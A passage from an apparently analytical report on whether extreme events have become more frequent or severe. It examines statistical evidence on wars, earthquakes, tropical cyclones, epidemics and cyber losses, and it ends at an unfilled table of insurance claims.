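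So we should expect a long quiet period somewhere in a record like this one, but that doesn't settle whether the years after 1940 were different from those before. The binomial test compares the two periods directly. If nothing changed, the probability that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would begin in the last 64 of 181 years is about 0.10. The halving in the frequency of large wars is suggestive but well within the range of chance, and Clauset calculates that the quiet would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

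Researchers who have looked for a change in the sizes of wars have mostly found one. In a 2018 post on a University of Oslo blog, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort took the 51 wars in Clauset's data with at least 7,061 deaths and looked for when the exponent α changed most. The best candidate was February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. α is 0.45 for the 37 wars before that date and 0.93 for the 14 after it, which would make very large wars much rarer.

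Hjort gives a p-value of 0.007 for this difference. The two-sided F test on the averages he reports gives about 0.035. Neither p-value is adjusted for the search over dates. His general test for a change at any date did not reject a constant exponent, and a version he tuned to detect a single change gave p = 0.06.

He also fitted a curve to all 95 wars, including the smaller ones. The median was 11,808 deaths before 1945 and 5,330 after it, so ordinary wars seem to have shrunk as well as the largest. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) developed this approach into a model of the whole distribution and found 1950 to be the most likely date of a change. In the University of Oslo magazine Apollon, Hjort and Nygård are more confident that the sizes of wars changed than about when. Their best guess is the Korean War, but they consider 1945 and the end of the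 Vietnam War possible too.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) uses dates only to put the wars in order, so its results concern only severity. The method divides the list into segments and compares the full distribution of war sizes between them, without assuming a power law. As in Lu's model, a penalty limits the number of changepoints.

Fagan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which α changed from 1.05 to 1.55 after 300 of 600 events. Most existing methods failed, often by reporting many changes where there was only one. The best version of the new method typically placed the change within about 15 events of its true position. Only 32 percent of the changepoints it reported were within eight events, which is about three years of wars in the real data. It also reported many false changes when α had changed little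 or not at all. A second version, with a different penalty, was less precise but usually gave the right answer in those cases. They therefore have the most confidence in changes that both versions find.

Analysis of the combined Correlates of War data, which here include civil and colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. A second dataset, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, gave similar dates, along with possible changes in 1840, the mid-1930s and 1994. The most consistent result is that wars were unusually severe between about 1910 and 1950. This could reflect a return to earlier conditions after 1950 rather than a long decline.

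Combining types of war can make a change in their mix look like a change in severity. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, warn that the Correlates of War death figures for interstate, civil and colonial wars are not comparable, because those for civil and colonial wars often include deaths outside battle. Death tolls can vary widely depending on which deaths are counted. Estimates of the total death toll of the nineteenth-century Taiping rebellion in China are commonly 20 to 30 million, while the Correlates of War project records about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the rebellion's second phase.

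The choice between 1945 and 1950 also matters because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, two of the largest wars on record, both began between those dates. Choosing 1950 moves them from the later period to the earlier one.

### Deaths per head

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 interstate and civil wars from Gleditsch's dataset. The number of new wars varied around three a year with no obvious trend, so he concentrated on sizes. For every year from 1859 to 1970, he estimated the probability that wars above a given size later made up a smaller share of the total. He then averaged this probability over nine sizes.

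With unadjusted death tolls, the average probability of a decline never exceeded 0.37. This is slightly too low, because one of the nine sizes is the dataset's minimum of 1,000 deaths. Every war reaches that size, so the probability of a decline there is always zero. Leaving it out would raise the maximum to about 0.42, still below 0.5. When van Weezel divided each death toll by world population, the average rose above 0.66 from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947.

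Dividing war deaths by world population can produce a decline even if nothing about wars has changed. World population grew from about 1.3 billion in 1850 to 6.1 billion in 2000. If war sizes followed the same power law throughout, with α = 0.53, wars above any given number of deaths per head would have become 57 percent less frequent. Clauset objects that the adjustment assumes more people automatically means larger wars, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He makes a similar objection to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries, which grows roughly with the square of the number of countries.

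Spagat and colleagues defend adjusting war deaths for population by comparing the adjustment with homicide rates. In 2018, India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its homicide rate. Both facts are useful. Deaths per head measure the danger to an average person, for whom the world has probably become safer. The danger of a war that kills 10 million people depends on the absolute sizes of wars, and van Weezel finds no convincing decline in those. His results suggest, however, that wars have not grown in proportion to the population.

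Lacina and colleagues also report that the risk of dying in battle fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. But that risk, like a yearly total, combines the frequency of wars with their severity.

### Is an unchanged exponent evidence of an unchanged risk?

Braumoeller fitted a power law to war sizes before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that the slopes were equal. He concluded that wars are as likely to escalate as they ever were. He estimates that if the world continues to have 50 wars a century, there is a 13 percent chance that at least one will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle.

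In a review of the book, Spagat calls the case for an unchanged distribution "weak and confused". Failing to reject equal slopes does not show that the slopes are equal. Even if they were, the distributions could differ in other ways, such as in scale, and Spagat objects that Braumoeller assumes they do not. He also objects to extending the fitted curves to wars a hundred or a thousand times larger than any in the data.

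Hjort's figures show how little such a test can establish. With 37 wars before a known date and 14 after it, the test has 80 percent power only if α changes by a factor of at least 2.4. The 95 percent interval for α in the later group runs from 0.51 to 1.47. One in 12 of the wars above 7,061 deaths would kill more than a million people if α were 0.51, but only about one in 1,400 would if it were 1.47.

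Braumoeller did not address Spagat directly, but his argument can serve as a reply. He holds that the decline is within the normal range of variation and that earlier peaceful periods also ended. Too few wars have taken place to show whether the risk has fallen or stayed the same. If the earlier record is the best available guide to how large wars can become, it makes sense to keep using it until there is good evidence against it.

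That is a reasonable rule for planning, where underestimating the risk is the worse mistake. It goes too far as a description of the past, because estimates by Hjort and by Nygård and colleagues suggest that wars have been smaller since the middle of the century. Given the evidence from both lists, a moderate fall in severity and no change are both plausible. Spagat's point about extrapolation also applies to the 13 percent estimate, which depends on the shape of the tail beyond the largest war ever fought.

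### How a war becomes large

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studies how deaths accumulate from year to year instead of comparing the final sizes of wars. A war's size depends on how many people die in the first year, how long the war lasts, and how much the fighting intensifies or subsides each year, not on how often wars start. A three-year war that begins with 5,000 deaths a year and stays at that level kills 15,000 people. If deaths double each year, it kills 35,000.

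The data cover 299 civil conflicts and 22 interstate conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In 44 percent of cases, recorded deaths were the same from one year to the next, though often only because the compilers had spread a total evenly over several years. In the remaining cases, increases and decreases of a given proportion were about equally common. In any further year of fighting, a war had roughly a 10 percent chance of becoming at least twice as deadly and a 1 percent chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly.

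Large civil wars were an exception, because once one killed more than about 500 people a year, it tended to become less deadly the next year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large interstate wars. They suggest that governments can keep raising taxes and conscripting soldiers, and that allies can join in, while rebels run out of people and money sooner. But the interstate evidence is thin, with 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts.

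To test whether escalation affects the sizes of civil wars, researchers simulated wars by drawing a first-year death toll and a duration from the historical data, then multiplying the deaths by a randomly drawn factor each year to represent escalation. The simulated sizes closely matched the real ones. Without escalation, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

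The civil-war model had to be adapted for interstate wars, because too few of these wars have yearly data. The adapted model removed the tendency of large wars to subside, used the shorter durations of interstate wars, and multiplied first-year deaths by 20. It came close to the actual sizes of interstate wars since 1823 but produced slightly too few of the very largest. Applying two escalation factors a year instead of one corrected this. A model without escalation did not produce enough large wars.

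The agreement is less impressive for interstate wars than for civil wars, because Clauset and colleagues chose the adjustments after seeing the sizes they had to reproduce. They also note that other versions of the model fit. The model uses the same escalation factors for the whole period, so a good fit shows that the record can be explained without a change in escalation, but it doesn't rule one out.

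A simplified version shows how escalation affects α. Suppose that a war has an even chance of ending each year, and that if it continues, the fighting becomes either ten times as deadly or a tenth as deadly, with equal probability. The sizes then have a power-law tail, with α given by

½ × (10^α + 10^(−α))/2 = 1,

where the first ½ is the chance that the war continues. The solution is α = 0.57, close to Clauset's estimate of 0.53 for interstate wars. If the yearly swings widen from tenfold to twentyfold, α falls to 0.44. Wars start as often as before, last as long, and are still as likely to subside as to intensify, but a larger share of them become enormous.

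The same mechanism makes individual wars hard to predict. For hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, the model of Clauset and colleagues gives death tolls mostly between 1,000 and a million. The most likely toll is around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria, and around 50,000 in China and India. A country's size matters much less than how the fighting develops after it starts.

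## What do earthquakes, storms and epidemics show?

Of the three hazards, tropical cyclones come closest to showing a steady count and rising severity, though better satellites account for part of the apparent rise. Earthquakes provide far more events than wars do, but when small earthquakes are missing from the records, the gap can look exactly like a change in severity. The frequency of epidemics has varied widely over four centuries, but there have been too few epidemics to tell whether their severity has also varied.

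### The Gutenberg–Richter law

In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described how the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises. If N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some region and period, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

The b-value is usually close to 1, so each extra unit of magnitude means a tenth as many earthquakes and about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy. The tail exponent of the energy released is therefore α = b/1.5, or about 0.67 when b = 1. (Energy is not the same as harm, since a strong earthquake far out at sea may kill nobody.)

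The other constant, a, is the logarithm of the number of earthquakes above magnitude 0, which researchers usually have to extrapolate from larger ones using b. *Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency–Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (Zhou, Zhang and Mousavi, 2026) describes a as representing the earthquake rate, but its value also depends on b. If b falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while the number of earthquakes above magnitude 3 stays the same, a falls by 0.3. This suggests that earthquakes have become half as frequent, even though those above magnitude 7 have become 2.5 times as frequent.

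The law can't hold at every size, because an α of 0.67 implies an infinite average energy. According to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, a curve that bends downwards at the largest magnitudes fits better. The same review describes a disputed hypothesis that some great earthquakes, known as dragon-kings, grow by a different mechanism from the rest. The evidence so far is only suggestive, but if the hypothesis is right, a steady b among small earthquakes is little reassurance about the largest ones.

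### Earthquakes that go unrecorded

The standard estimate of b is

b̂ = 0.434/(average magnitude − threshold),

where 0.434 is 1/ln 10 and the average covers all earthquakes above the threshold. This is the Hill estimator applied to magnitudes. To look for changes, seismologists compare two periods or move a window of a fixed number of earthquakes through the catalogue.

The threshold must be at or above the completeness magnitude, the level above which the network records nearly every earthquake. Godano, Petrillo and Lippiello (2023), in *Evaluating the incompleteness magnitude using an unbiased estimate of the b value*, propose a check based on the exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If small earthquakes are missing, the amounts by which magnitudes exceed the threshold have a standard deviation smaller than their mean. By this test, the catalogues for Southern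 California and New Zealand are complete from magnitude 2.5. The Japanese catalogue failed even at thresholds around magnitude 4.5, the highest with enough earthquakes to test. Godano and his co-authors also correct for a small-sample bias, which makes b̂ about 2 percent too high with 50 earthquakes.

Completeness changes fastest after a large earthquake, when its vibrations and those of its bigger aftershocks drown out the smaller ones. Lippiello and Petrillo (2023), in *b-more-incomplete and b-more positive*, give an approximate formula. At t days after a mainshock of magnitude m, the completeness magnitude is about m − log₁₀ t − 4.25, give or take a quarter of a unit. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, the catalogue would be complete only above about 4.75 a quarter of an hour later, and above 2.75 a day later. (Lu largely avoided this problem by using deep earthquakes.)

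Missing small earthquakes make b̂ too low. After an earthquake, this error can be mistaken for the fall in b that some seismologists have proposed as a warning of a larger earthquake, even when no larger one is coming.

In *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?*, Prabowo and Petrillo (2026) simulated 500 aftershock sequences to measure the error in estimates of b. Each sequence followed a magnitude 7.2 mainshock and had a true b of 1. They deleted the earthquakes that a real network would probably have missed, about half of those in a typical sequence. The standard estimate was 12 percent too low with a threshold of magnitude 1.0 and almost 10 percent too low with a threshold of 2.0. More earthquakes would not have corrected this, since chance variation between the sequences was only 1 to 3 percent.

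### Using differences in magnitude

Van der Elst (2021), in *B-positive*, found a way to estimate b without knowing the completeness magnitude at each moment. The b-positive estimator takes the difference in magnitude between each earthquake and the next one in the catalogue, and keeps only the increases. In its simplest form, it is

b₊ = 0.434/(average increase).

For example, if successive earthquakes have magnitudes 3.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.6, 2.5 and 2.8, the increases from one to the next are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, which gives b₊ = 0.87.

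The method relies on a property of the exponential distribution. The amounts by which earthquakes above magnitude 2 exceed 2 have the same distribution as the amounts by which earthquakes above magnitude 4 exceed 4. Each earthquake's magnitude can therefore serve as the threshold for the next earthquake. If the next one is larger, the difference in magnitude follows an exponential distribution with the same b.

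Lippiello and Petrillo explain why missing earthquakes do little harm. If the network records a magnitude 2.9 aftershock, its detection limit at that moment was no higher than 2.9, and the limit keeps falling as the vibrations die away. The network will therefore record any later earthquake above 2.9 in the same place, unless a larger one intervenes. Many smaller earthquakes may be missing from the catalogue, but the increases in magnitude from one recorded earthquake to the next still have the right distribution.

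B-positive is less precise than the standard estimate because it uses only pairs of consecutive earthquakes in which the second is larger, which are about half of all pairs. In a complete catalogue, it therefore needs about twice as many earthquakes for the same precision. Detecting a fall in b from 1.0 to 0.9 would take about 2,800 earthquakes on each side of the change, instead of 1,400.

When van der Elst applied the method to several recent foreshock sequences, b still fell and recovered, but by less than earlier work had reported. Measurement error alone could not explain these changes, but they may be too subtle for a real-time alarm. Lippiello and Petrillo reanalysed the same sequences with modified versions of the method and also concluded that the small changes were real.

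Van der Elst and Page (2023), in *a-positive*, tested a corresponding estimator of earthquake frequency on the aftershocks of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California. It produced more precise and less biased rates than traditional methods. Seismologists can therefore correct for changes in detection when estimating both the number of earthquakes and their sizes.

### How reliable is b-positive?

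A network records some earthquakes below its completeness magnitude and misses others of the same size, so it can record one earthquake and miss a larger one that follows. It is more likely to miss small increases in magnitude than large ones, which makes b₊ too low. Ignoring increases below a minimum, such as 0.2, and subtracting that minimum from the rest reduces this error. Lippiello, Godano and Petrillo (2026), in *Improving estimates of the b-value in regional catalogs*, calculate that the error falls below about 1 percent if the minimum is twice the width of the zone of partial detection.

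However, the right minimum depends on the network. Muntendam-Bos (2024), in *B-Positive for Induced Seismicity Catalogs With Time-Varying Incompleteness?*, warns that the low minimums common in studies of earthquakes caused by human activity lead to significant underestimates, using the catalogue for Groningen in the Netherlands as an example. If changes to the network widen or narrow the zone of partial detection, b₊ can change without any change in the earthquakes.

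Consecutive earthquakes in a regional catalogue may also be hundreds of kilometres apart, in areas with different detection limits. The b-more-positive estimator allows for this by comparing each earthquake with the next larger one nearby. Its results for Japan, Italy, New Zealand and two parts of California indicated that conventional methods underestimate b in real catalogues as well as simulated ones. It also uses more pairs, but this can make its estimates look more precise than they are. In tests with the software package *SeismoStats* (2025), the estimates varied more than the usual formula for the standard error predicts, so an analyst who relied on that formula would report too many significant changes.

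Another variant, b-more-incomplete, first deletes every earthquake that follows a larger one within a short time (200 seconds in Prabowo and Petrillo's study). This removes data from the period when detection is most erratic. In the simulations with half the earthquakes missing, the average error was 0.3 percent and the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.2 percent. The standard estimator had a standard deviation of 0.7 percent when no earthquakes were missing, so b-more-incomplete would need roughly ten times as many earthquakes to match that precision.

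The choice of estimator makes a large difference in three real aftershock sequences from California.

| Sequence | Recorded earthquakes | Standard b̂, threshold 1.0 | Standard b̂, threshold 2.0 | b-more-incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landers, 1992 | 16,749 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Hector Mine, 1999 | 16,636 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Ridgecrest, 2019 | 14,308 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Nobody knows the true b-values of these sequences, so the last column may be wrong. But the standard estimate for Landers more than doubles when the threshold rises by one unit, which can't happen if the catalogue is complete and follows the Gutenberg–Richter law. The lower estimate, 0.39, has a standard error of only 0.002, but the narrow interval around it would have been useless as a guide to the true b-value.

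Lombardi, Faenza and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *An experiment on earthquake size distribution estimations reveals unexpected large epistemic uncertainty* by applying several common methods to earthquakes in Central Italy. Differences between methods mattered more than the uncertainty within each one. A lower b in a new study may therefore reflect only a change of method, so a fair comparison has to use the same method before and after the supposed change.

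Even then, a change can be hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues studied the Longmenshan fault zone in China before the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008. The standard estimate fell from about 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and b-positive fell from about 1.2 to about 0.5. They take the fall in b-positive as support for a real build-up of stress, because b-positive is less sensitive to changes in the network. An earlier study of the 10 to 31 years before the earthquake had found only a slight decrease. Zhou and colleagues chose a shorter window around an earthquake whose date they already knew, and present their results as a basis for testing such signals in advance.

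Prabowo and Petrillo simulated no real changes in b, so their results show that the new estimators avoid false changes but not how well they detect true ones. The methods also assume that the distribution of magnitudes doesn't depend on time, and Prabowo and Petrillo warn that real changes could be hard to separate from detection effects.

### Are tropical cyclones becoming more intense?

About 80 to 90 tropical cyclones form around the world each year, and roughly half become hurricanes, with sustained winds of at least 119 kilometres an hour. In 2005 Peter Webster and colleagues reported in *Science* that the number of hurricanes in categories 4 and 5, the strongest on a five-category scale, had risen from 171 in 1975–1989 to 269 in 1990–2004. The share of hurricanes in these two categories rose from about a fifth in the 1970s to about a third, while the total number of hurricanes hardly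 changed.

Each period had nearly 800 hurricanes, so the rise is too large to be due to chance, but a change in measurement can explain it. Most cyclones never pass near a weather station or a research aircraft, so forecasters estimate their winds from how the clouds look in satellite images. In the 1970s and 1980s the images were coarser and some oceans had poor coverage, so a forecaster could easily miss the small, clear eye that marks an intense storm and rate the storm too low.

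Philip Klotzbach and Christopher Landsea repeated the analysis in 2015 for the years 1990 to 2014, when observations were more consistent. The number of category 4 and 5 hurricanes fell slightly and their share of all hurricanes rose slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant. Klotzbach and Landsea concluded that better observation was the main reason for the earlier increase.

In a 2020 study, James Kossin and colleagues reduced satellite images from 1979 to 2017 to a common resolution and used one computer program to estimate every storm's winds. Of the estimates that reached hurricane strength, the share in category 3 or above still rose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment put the increase at about 6 percent per decade, or about a quarter over the whole period. This method counts repeated estimates during each storm, so storms that stay intense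 for longer also raise the share.

The panel considered it likely (at least a 66 percent probability) that the share of cyclones worldwide that reached category 3 to 5 had increased over four decades, but it had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number. Counts from different periods are hard to compare because modern instruments detect brief, weak storms that forecasters would once have missed. Klotzbach and other researchers found in 2022 that short-lived storms had increased since 1990, probably because of better detection, while the number of hurricanes had fallen.

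The most plausible reading of the record is therefore that hurricanes have shifted moderately towards intense storms but have not become more frequent. The original estimate, that the share of intense storms rose by more than half, was mostly a result of changes in how storms were observed.

Physical theory makes the smaller trend easier to believe. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm sea water, and a theory that Emanuel developed in the 1980s gives an upper limit for their winds. That limit generally rises as the sea warms, so researchers had a reason to expect stronger storms before the record was long enough to show them. No comparable theory predicts how many cyclones form each year.

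### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to treat the frequency and severity of epidemics separately. It measures severity as intensity, which is the number of deaths per year of the epidemic divided by world population. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Intensity differs from the total deaths that Cirillo and Taleb analysed, since a slow epidemic can kill many people at a low intensity.

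The main dataset covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. Deaths and duration are known for 182 of them, another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the death tolls of the remaining 105 are unknown. Marani and colleagues merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease into one epidemic. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to measure how diseases spread without vaccines and effective treatments, which ended many later epidemics.

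A generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ = 1.40 fits the 151 epidemics with intensities above 0.001 per thousand per year, so α is about 0.71. According to the fitted curve, about one epidemic in 280 would be as intense as the 1918 pandemic.

If P is the probability that a single epidemic stays below a given intensity, the probability that all n epidemics in a year stay below it is P^n. Marani and colleagues averaged this over the actual yearly numbers of epidemics in each 20-year window. They used the same P throughout, so the risk changes only when the number of epidemics does.

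| Conditions | Average wait for an epidemic as intense as 1918's |
|---|---|
| Frequency of epidemics around 1918 | 91 years |
| Frequency in 2000–2019 | 400 years |
| Three times the frequency in 2000–2019 | 127 years |
| Conventional model with a constant risk | 235 years |

The third row reflects evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. Marani and colleagues estimate that if epidemics keep occurring as often as they have recently, one as intense as COVID-19 was in its first 72 weeks would occur once in 59 years. If lockdowns and other measures cut COVID-19 deaths to an eighth of what they would have been, an epidemic as intense as an uncontrolled COVID-19 would occur once in 209 years, and a person who lives to 100 would have a 38 percent chance of experiencing one.

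The fit is good over almost four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show that severity stayed constant. The main analysis pools all the epidemics and assumes one distribution for every period, and a mixture of milder and more severe periods could also produce a smooth, heavy-tailed curve. Even if the 151 epidemics followed an exact power law, comparing the earlier half with the later half would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in α only if α differed by a factor of about 1.6. A fall from 0.71 to 0.5 would probably go unnoticed.

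The estimate for today also combines a modern count with severities from before 1945. Since then, antibiotics, vaccines and intensive care could have lowered intensities, while air travel could have raised them. Medicine may also have stopped some outbreaks before they became large enough to enter the record, which would appear in the model as a fall in frequency. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting affect the count, but they expect this problem mainly in the earliest part of the record.

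The published interval for the 400-year figure, 332 to 489 years, is too narrow for a forecast. It comes from randomly changing each historical intensity by up to 50 percent, so it covers errors in the records but not the uncertainty from having so few epidemics. With only 151 intensities, the standard large-sample formula for a generalized Pareto fit gives a range of about 150 to 1,100 years for the average wait.

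Detecting a 10 percent fall in α would require 1,400 epidemics from before the change and 1,400 from after it. At the historical pace of 151 epidemics in 345 years, each set would take about 3,200 years to collect. The Ridgecrest sequence alone contained ten times as many earthquakes as one set requires. Because epidemics are so few, a theory of how their severity should change would be especially valuable, as it is for cyclones. Models of contagion can produce power-law outbreak sizes for single diseases in small populations, but Marani and colleagues know of none that explains the distribution of intensities worldwide.

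## What do records of cyber losses show?

Malicious cyber incidents have become far more frequent over the past two decades, and attacks rose sharply again in the autumn of 2026. It is much less clear whether losses have become more severe. The largest database lists more than 100,000 incidents, a longer record than exists for wars or epidemics, but few of them have a known cost, and fewer still are large enough to help estimate the tail exponent α.

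### Three databases

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared three databases of incidents at companies and public institutions.

| Database | Incidents | With a known cost | With a known number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen | 111,253 | 5,789 | 90,821 |
| SAS OpRisk Global | 2,123 | 2,123 | – |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 8,926 | – | 6,733 |

Advisen, a commercial data provider, finds cases by searching government websites, court records and news. More than 80 percent of its cases come from the United States. SAS lists publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and the researchers searched the descriptions of these losses for cyber events. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, lists American data breaches and how many records each exposed, but not what they cost.

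The study separates malicious incidents, such as hacking or theft by employees, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. A third group covers privacy violations by the company itself, and a fourth covers everything else. Costs vary widely within each group. The median malicious incident in the Advisen data cost $150,000, while the mean was $17.8 million.

### Incidents that enter the record late

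Incidents in Advisen's database went unnoticed for a median of 33 days. Advisen then took a median of another 538 days, and a mean of 836, to add them.

Delays this long can make a rapid rise look like a fall. Suppose incidents double every year and the delay between an incident and its entry in the database has an exponential distribution with a median of 538 days. The latest year would then have about a quarter fewer entries than the year before. When Eling and colleagues reconstructed the Advisen database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, malicious incidents appeared to decline at the end of every version.

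To correct for the delay, they used older incidents to estimate what share of a month's eventual total arrives after one month, two months and so on. They then scaled up the incomplete recent months, first for late entry and then for late discovery. The correction works only if past delays are a good guide to recent ones. Advisen began collecting data in 2007 but created most of its entries much later, especially in 2016–2018, so part of the 538 days comes from catching up on old cases. If new cases now enter faster than estimated, the correction exaggerates recent growth.

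Reporting delays can also lengthen. According to UNSW Business School's *Data breach reporting crisis*, companies took two quarters to report 65 percent of the larger Californian breaches from early 2012, and three quarters to report the same share of those from late 2021.

Eling and colleagues corrected only the number of incidents, because too few incidents had a known cost. The latest years will look more severe than they were if large losses reach the database sooner than small ones, and less severe if lawsuits take years to settle.

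### Exponential growth in malicious incidents

After the correction, the logarithm of the monthly number of malicious incidents in Advisen rises almost in a straight line, so the event rate λ grew exponentially. One version of the changepoint test found a dip between March 2018 and December 2019. The dip disappeared when the researchers added random noise, to allow for correlation between months, and kept the result with the fewest changepoints. Because added noise also hides real changes, the evidence that incidents multiplied is much stronger than the evidence that their growth rate was constant.

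The number of negligent incidents in Advisen also grew exponentially, with an interruption from July 2014 to November 2016. Privacy violations peaked around the start of 2017 and then fell, perhaps because companies had learned from a wave of lawsuits to comply with two American laws on contacting consumers.

The SAS data make it less likely that the growth consists only of small incidents. Malicious cyber events costing more than $100,000 also became more frequent, while operational losses unrelated to cyber risk became less frequent. If the increase were due only to inflation or larger companies pushing more losses over the fixed threshold, the non-cyber losses should have become more frequent too.

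A doubling of λ is easy to detect once the incidents are recorded, but with delays this long a company may underestimate its risk for years. In Eling and colleagues' economic model, such a company buys too little insurance and spends too little on protection.

### Three conclusions about severity

The researchers compared the full distribution of loss sizes from year to year, using a test that responds to changes in its centre or spread. In Advisen, the costs of malicious incidents shifted down after 2003 and up after 2018. In SAS, they shifted down after 2003 and then stayed the same. The costs of negligent incidents shifted down in both databases in the late 2010s. Most of these changes were significant only under the less strict of two ways of calculating p-values.

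Over time, the typical malicious breach exposed fewer records, possibly because attackers had begun targeting smaller firms too. During the same period, the upper tail of the size distribution appeared to become heavier for both malicious and negligent breaches.

Eling and colleagues have summarised their findings on severity in three different ways. An earlier version of the paper by Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022) reported a shift towards smaller losses, in both money and records. The 2023 version found no significant increase in severity. In a later summary, they concluded that financial losses from malicious incidents had become more severe since 2018. In the 2023 version, that shift appears in only one database, and late entries matter most for the years after 2018.

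They also checked whether companies had been hiding certain kinds of incident. At different times, American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, so a change in the recorded incidents after a law took effect would suggest that the earlier record was selective. They compared the six months before and after in 17 states and mostly found no significant difference. But a state needed only ten incidents in each period to be included, and with that few, even the exact test of α has 80 percent power only if α changes by a factor of about 3.5.

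### The tail exponents

The following estimates come from regressing the logarithm of each loss's rank on the logarithm of its size. The number of losses used for each estimate is in brackets.

| Loss and database | α, malicious | α, negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Money, Advisen | 0.90 (87) | 0.64 (34) |
| Money, SAS | 0.97 (67) | 1.15 (43) |
| Records, Advisen | 0.82 (332) | 0.74 (27) |
| Records, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 0.43 (572) | 0.50 (1,218) |

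Seven of the eight estimates of α are below 1, which implies an infinite mean, although half of the 95 percent intervals extend above 1. Cyber losses are not clearly heavier-tailed than other operational losses in SAS, for which α is 1.05 in malicious cases and 1.11 in negligent ones.

Estimates of α depend heavily on the choice of data and threshold. For records exposed in malicious breaches, one database gives an α almost twice as high as the other. For negligent breaches in Advisen, α is 0.38 when estimated from the largest 2,055 breaches and 0.74 when estimated from the largest 27. A change in what a database collects could therefore easily look like a change in α.

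The 2023 paper contradicts itself on how α has moved. Its introduction states that the tail index, which is α, fell for malicious incidents and was unchanged or rose for negligent ones. The results section reports almost the opposite:

- For money lost, α rose slightly in malicious cases, so the tail became a little lighter. In negligent cases it was fairly stable, with a tendency to fall.
- For records exposed, the two databases disagree about malicious cases. In negligent cases α fell after 2016 in both, so the tail became heavier.

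The introduction probably contains a slip. If its "tail index" meant the heaviness of the tail, the two passages would agree.

There are too few large financial losses on record to detect anything but a big change in α. Advisen lists 53,317 malicious incidents, of which 2,476 have a known cost, and the estimate of α uses the largest 87 of those. If half of the 87 came before a known date and half after it, a test would have 80 percent power only if α changed by a factor of about 1.8 or more. With the 572 malicious breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a test could detect a change by a factor of about 1.3. The breach data are therefore better suited to finding a change in α, but they measure size by the number of records exposed, which is a poor measure of harm.

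### Why earlier studies disagree

Eling and colleagues review several earlier studies, which disagree even about frequency. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the number or size of data breaches from 2005 to 2015, while Romanosky found that the number of cyber incidents grew in the same years. Wheatley and colleagues found that both frequency and severity were rising, but only for hacking. Jung found that severity was stable until 2014 and then grew quickly.

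The studies used different databases and definitions, and none corrected for reporting delay, which alone could hide growth in the last years of a short record. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found a substantial increase in reported events between 2008 and 2016. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, however, found no significant change in the frequency of large damages in French police complaints before the COVID-19 pandemic.

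Results for the tail conflict as well. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated how the tail changed over time for each type of event. Severity increased for malicious data breaches, phishing and extortion, and decreased for privacy violations. The increases are hard to reconcile with the slightly lighter tail that Eling and colleagues found for malicious losses. *A comprehensive model for cyber risk based on marked point processes* (Zeller and Scherer, 2021) describes another study, limited to large breaches, in which the best fit had an exponent that declined over time.

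*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), one of the earliest studies, estimated the exponent α at 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per event. The exponent stayed stable even though losses grew strongly until July 2006 and then levelled off.

They trace this exponent to the sizes of organisations. The largest possible loss grows roughly as an organisation's size to the power 1.3. If the share of organisations larger than S falls as 1/S, the share of losses above V falls as V^(−1/1.3), which gives α = 0.77. Severity could therefore change even if attackers behaved the same way. For example, if the power rose from 1.3 to 1.5 because large organisations stored more data about each customer, α would fall to 0.67.

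Maillart and Sornette also calculate that with α = 0.7, total losses since the start of the record grow as t^(1/0.7), so doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical total by 2.7. They suggest that privacy is therefore becoming less and less secure. But the total grows this way even if λ and α stay constant and the next ten years are no more dangerous than the last ten, because a longer record has more chances to include an enormous breach.

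### Insurance claims from 2024 to 2026

Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can measure frequency per policy instead of relying on the losses that become public. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims from medium-sized and large companies, whose revenue averages about $2 billion. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Share with a loss | Claims with a loss per 100 policies | Average loss |
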